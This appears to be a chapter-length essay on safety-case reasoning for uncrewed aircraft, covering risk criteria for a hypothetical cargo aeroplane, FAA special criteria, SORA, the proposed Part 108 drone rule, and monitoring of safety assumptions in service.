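The uncrewed aeroplane kills about a third as many people as the crewed one, but it doubles the risk to those on the ground. Pilots choose their work and are paid for it, while the residents under the approach get little in return for the risk. The engineers should therefore compare the risk to each group separately, and the uncrewed aeroplane fails that test. Stoker and Simpson's definition covers only other airspace users, so applying it would not reveal the added risk to people on the ground.

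The uncrewed aeroplane does meet the absolute target of one death on the ground per million flight hours. An absolute target is easier to check, because engineers don't need to know how often pilots make mistakes. But it gives a manufacturer no reason to improve an aeroplane that already meets it, even if the improvement is cheap. The margin in this example is also small, since the aeroplane would miss the target if its true crash rate were 2.4 times the estimate.

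The requirement to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable covers cheap improvements. Suppose the operator has 50 of these aeroplanes and each flies 20,000 hours, for a total of a million hours. An extra sensor that prevents half of the crashes would save 0.21 lives on the ground. At $20,000 per aeroplane, the sensors would cost $1 million in total, or about $4.8 million for each death prevented. They would also save an aeroplane, which might cover their cost. At $200,000 per aeroplane, each death prevented would cost about $48 million, and the operator could reasonably argue that the money would save more lives elsewhere.

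On its own, this requirement would allow a very dangerous aircraft if every improvement were expensive. It works best with a ceiling on the risk, which is how Stoker and Simpson used it. A reasonable criterion for the cargo aeroplane would set two ceilings, the absolute target and the risk that the crewed version poses to each group, and then require any further improvement whose cost is proportionate. The aeroplane meets the absolute target without the $20,000 sensor, but it would need the sensor to be acceptable, because the sensor would bring the risk on the ground down to that of the crewed version.

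### Type certification

Approval routes differ in when regulators apply the criterion and in how much they rely on the FHA and PSSA. In type certification, where a regulator approves an aircraft's design, the criterion is mostly already in the rules and guidance, as a limit for each severity class. The FHA, PSSA and SSA cover the first five premises in some depth. The last premise gets less attention because the limits are the same whether or not the manufacturer could cheaply reduce the risk further.

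The FAA can write special criteria for an aircraft that does not fit its existing categories. For the F4.5, a small drone made by Flirtey, the Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) require that a probable failure not result in a loss of control or containment (keeping the drone within its intended area). Flirtey had to demonstrate this by test. The FAA also issued special criteria for Wing's Hummingbird drone, which have been in force since February 2024, according to the Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024).

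Tests of this kind provide direct evidence. If a manufacturer switches off a motor in flight and the drone lands safely, the manufacturer doesn't need a fault tree to show that the drone can land safely after that failure. But a manufacturer can test only the failures it thinks of, and the rule covers only probable ones. Such tests may be enough for a small drone flying over few people. The cargo aeroplane would need the full analysis as well, because some of its failure conditions must occur no more than once in a billion hours.

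### SORA and the order of the questions

SORA, the method that JARUS developed and EASA adopted for approving drone flights, begins with the operation instead of the aircraft's functions. The operator grades the ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and may lower the grade with measures such as a parachute. The operator then grades the air risk from how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft. The two grades determine the level of assurance, from I to VI, which sets how strong the evidence must be for the drone's design, the crew's training and the operator's procedures.

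The operator first assumes that the drone goes out of control and asks whom it might hit. This saves a lot of work for low-risk flights, because an operator surveying farmland, for example, doesn't have to classify every autopilot failure. At levels V and VI, however, the designer needs a safety assessment much like an FHA and PSSA.

The grades also don't account for how a drone might fail. Two drones of the same size and speed on the same route get the same initial ground risk, even if one depends on a single sensor. The cargo aeroplane is large and flies over houses, so its ground risk would probably be above the highest level that SORA covers, and it would need certification instead.

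### The proposed US rule for drones

In the United States, operators have needed a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" to fly drones beyond their sight, according to *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* by AUVSI, an industry association for uncrewed vehicles. The FAA proposed a general rule for these flights, Part 108, in August 2025 and is required by law to issue the final version by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the White House's regulatory office was still reviewing the final version on 3 December.

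The proposal summarised in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* would let drones of up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, fly at or below 400 feet without traditional airworthiness certificates. Manufacturers would instead develop and test them to industry standards that the FAA accepts. Lower-risk operators would need a permit, which the FAA could issue promptly. Operators with larger fleets or with heavier or faster drones would need a certificate and a safety management system. The proposal would set five categories of population density, with more restrictions in the denser ones, and would ban flights over large open-air gatherings.

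Much of the safety argument would therefore depend on the industry standards. If a standard requires an FHA, the manufacturer has to consider how each function can fail. If it requires only a list of tests, the committee that wrote it has in effect done the FHA for every drone built to that standard, including designs the committee never saw. The density categories would limit how many people are at risk but would not show how often a particular drone crashes.

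The proposed right-of-way rules show how a regulation can add an assumption to a safety case. Drones would give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but in some circumstances crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to drones. Ryan lists exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a drone's safety case could assume that the pilot of a non-broadcasting aircraft will move away, even though making that pilot legally responsible does not make a small drone easier to see.

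The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026. Ryan also notes that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

### What pilotless programmes disclose

Several companies are trying to apply these arguments. EHang's EH216-S, an air taxi that carries two passengers and no pilot, received a type certificate from China's aviation regulator in 2023. In the United States, Reliable Robotics is automating an existing cargo aeroplane, Wisk is developing an air taxi without a pilot on board, and Merlin is writing software to fly existing aircraft, at first with a pilot present. According to AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026), Elroy Air, the FAA and Louisiana completed a cargo demonstration in August 2026 with a remotely piloted hybrid-electric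 aircraft that takes off vertically.

Companies generally keep their safety assessments confidential, so outsiders can't compare one aircraft with another or check how a company classified a lost link, how quickly it expects a remote pilot to respond, or what risk to people on the ground it considers acceptable. Demonstrations and type certificates don't make this information public. A demonstration proves that an aircraft can complete a flight, and a type certificate is stronger evidence because a regulator has examined the design and accepted the manufacturer's case.

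A company has a stronger reason to keep its PSSA confidential than its FHA, because the PSSA describes the design in detail. It could publish its failure conditions, severity classes and main operating assumptions without revealing much about its software. Residents under a flight path and other companies with similar aircraft could then point out failure conditions the company missed.

### Reopening the assessment in service

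Approval does not settle whether the assumptions behind a safety case will stay true. After the first 737 MAX crash, there was evidence that crews might not respond as Boeing had assumed, but airlines kept flying the aircraft until the second crash less than five months later. For an autonomous aircraft, the operator and manufacturer should decide before the first flight what evidence would show that an assumption has failed, and what they will do about it. For the cargo aeroplane, the plan could include these entries:

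| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Immediate action |
|---|---|---|
| Each camera gives a wrong height once in 100,000 approaches | Three confirmed camera errors in 10,000 approaches | Stop relying on the cameras in the conditions involved |
| A remote pilot notices a problem in time | Recorded responses slower than the FHA allows | Give each pilot fewer aeroplanes |
| The emergency area is empty | A building permit or a planned festival | Choose another area |
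| A runway equipped for satellite landing is within reach | Notice of a closure | Do not dispatch the aeroplane |

The first threshold follows from the assumed error rate. At that rate, the two cameras together should give about 0.2 wrong heights in 10,000 approaches, and the chance of three or more is about 0.1%. At the airport with frequent low sun, where each camera is wrong in one approach in 2,000, the operator should see three errors within about 3,000 approaches. A fleet that makes 80 approaches a day would reach that number in less than six weeks. The comparator and altimeter would catch almost all of these errors, so the operator could discover the problem long before an accident.

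This works only if someone records the harmless errors. Under the proposed Part 108, operators would report flight hours, losses of control or communication, unplanned landings, and malfunctions that lead to flights into unauthorised areas. Engineers need the flight hours to turn a count of events into a rate. But a camera error that the comparator catches might not appear in any of these reports. The operator would have to send records of such errors to the manufacturer, which holds the FHA and can work out which failure conditions they affect.

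A failed assumption can affect much more than the part of the operation where it failed. Suppose the only fallback runway within reach closes for three months. If the link is lost and the aeroplane has nowhere to divert, an announced total loss of position is again hazardous instead of major, and its limit tightens from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Two false alarms in a row force the aeroplane to divert and have a probability of 10⁻⁶ even if they are independent, so the design no longer meets the limit.

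The camera software is affected too, because level C was enough only while the loss of position was classified as major. No supplier could redevelop the software to level B before the runway reopened. The operator should therefore suspend the flights or find another fallback. If it finds one, the engineers must check that the aeroplane can reach it from every point on the route with the fuel on board, then update the FHA and the assurance case before flights resume.
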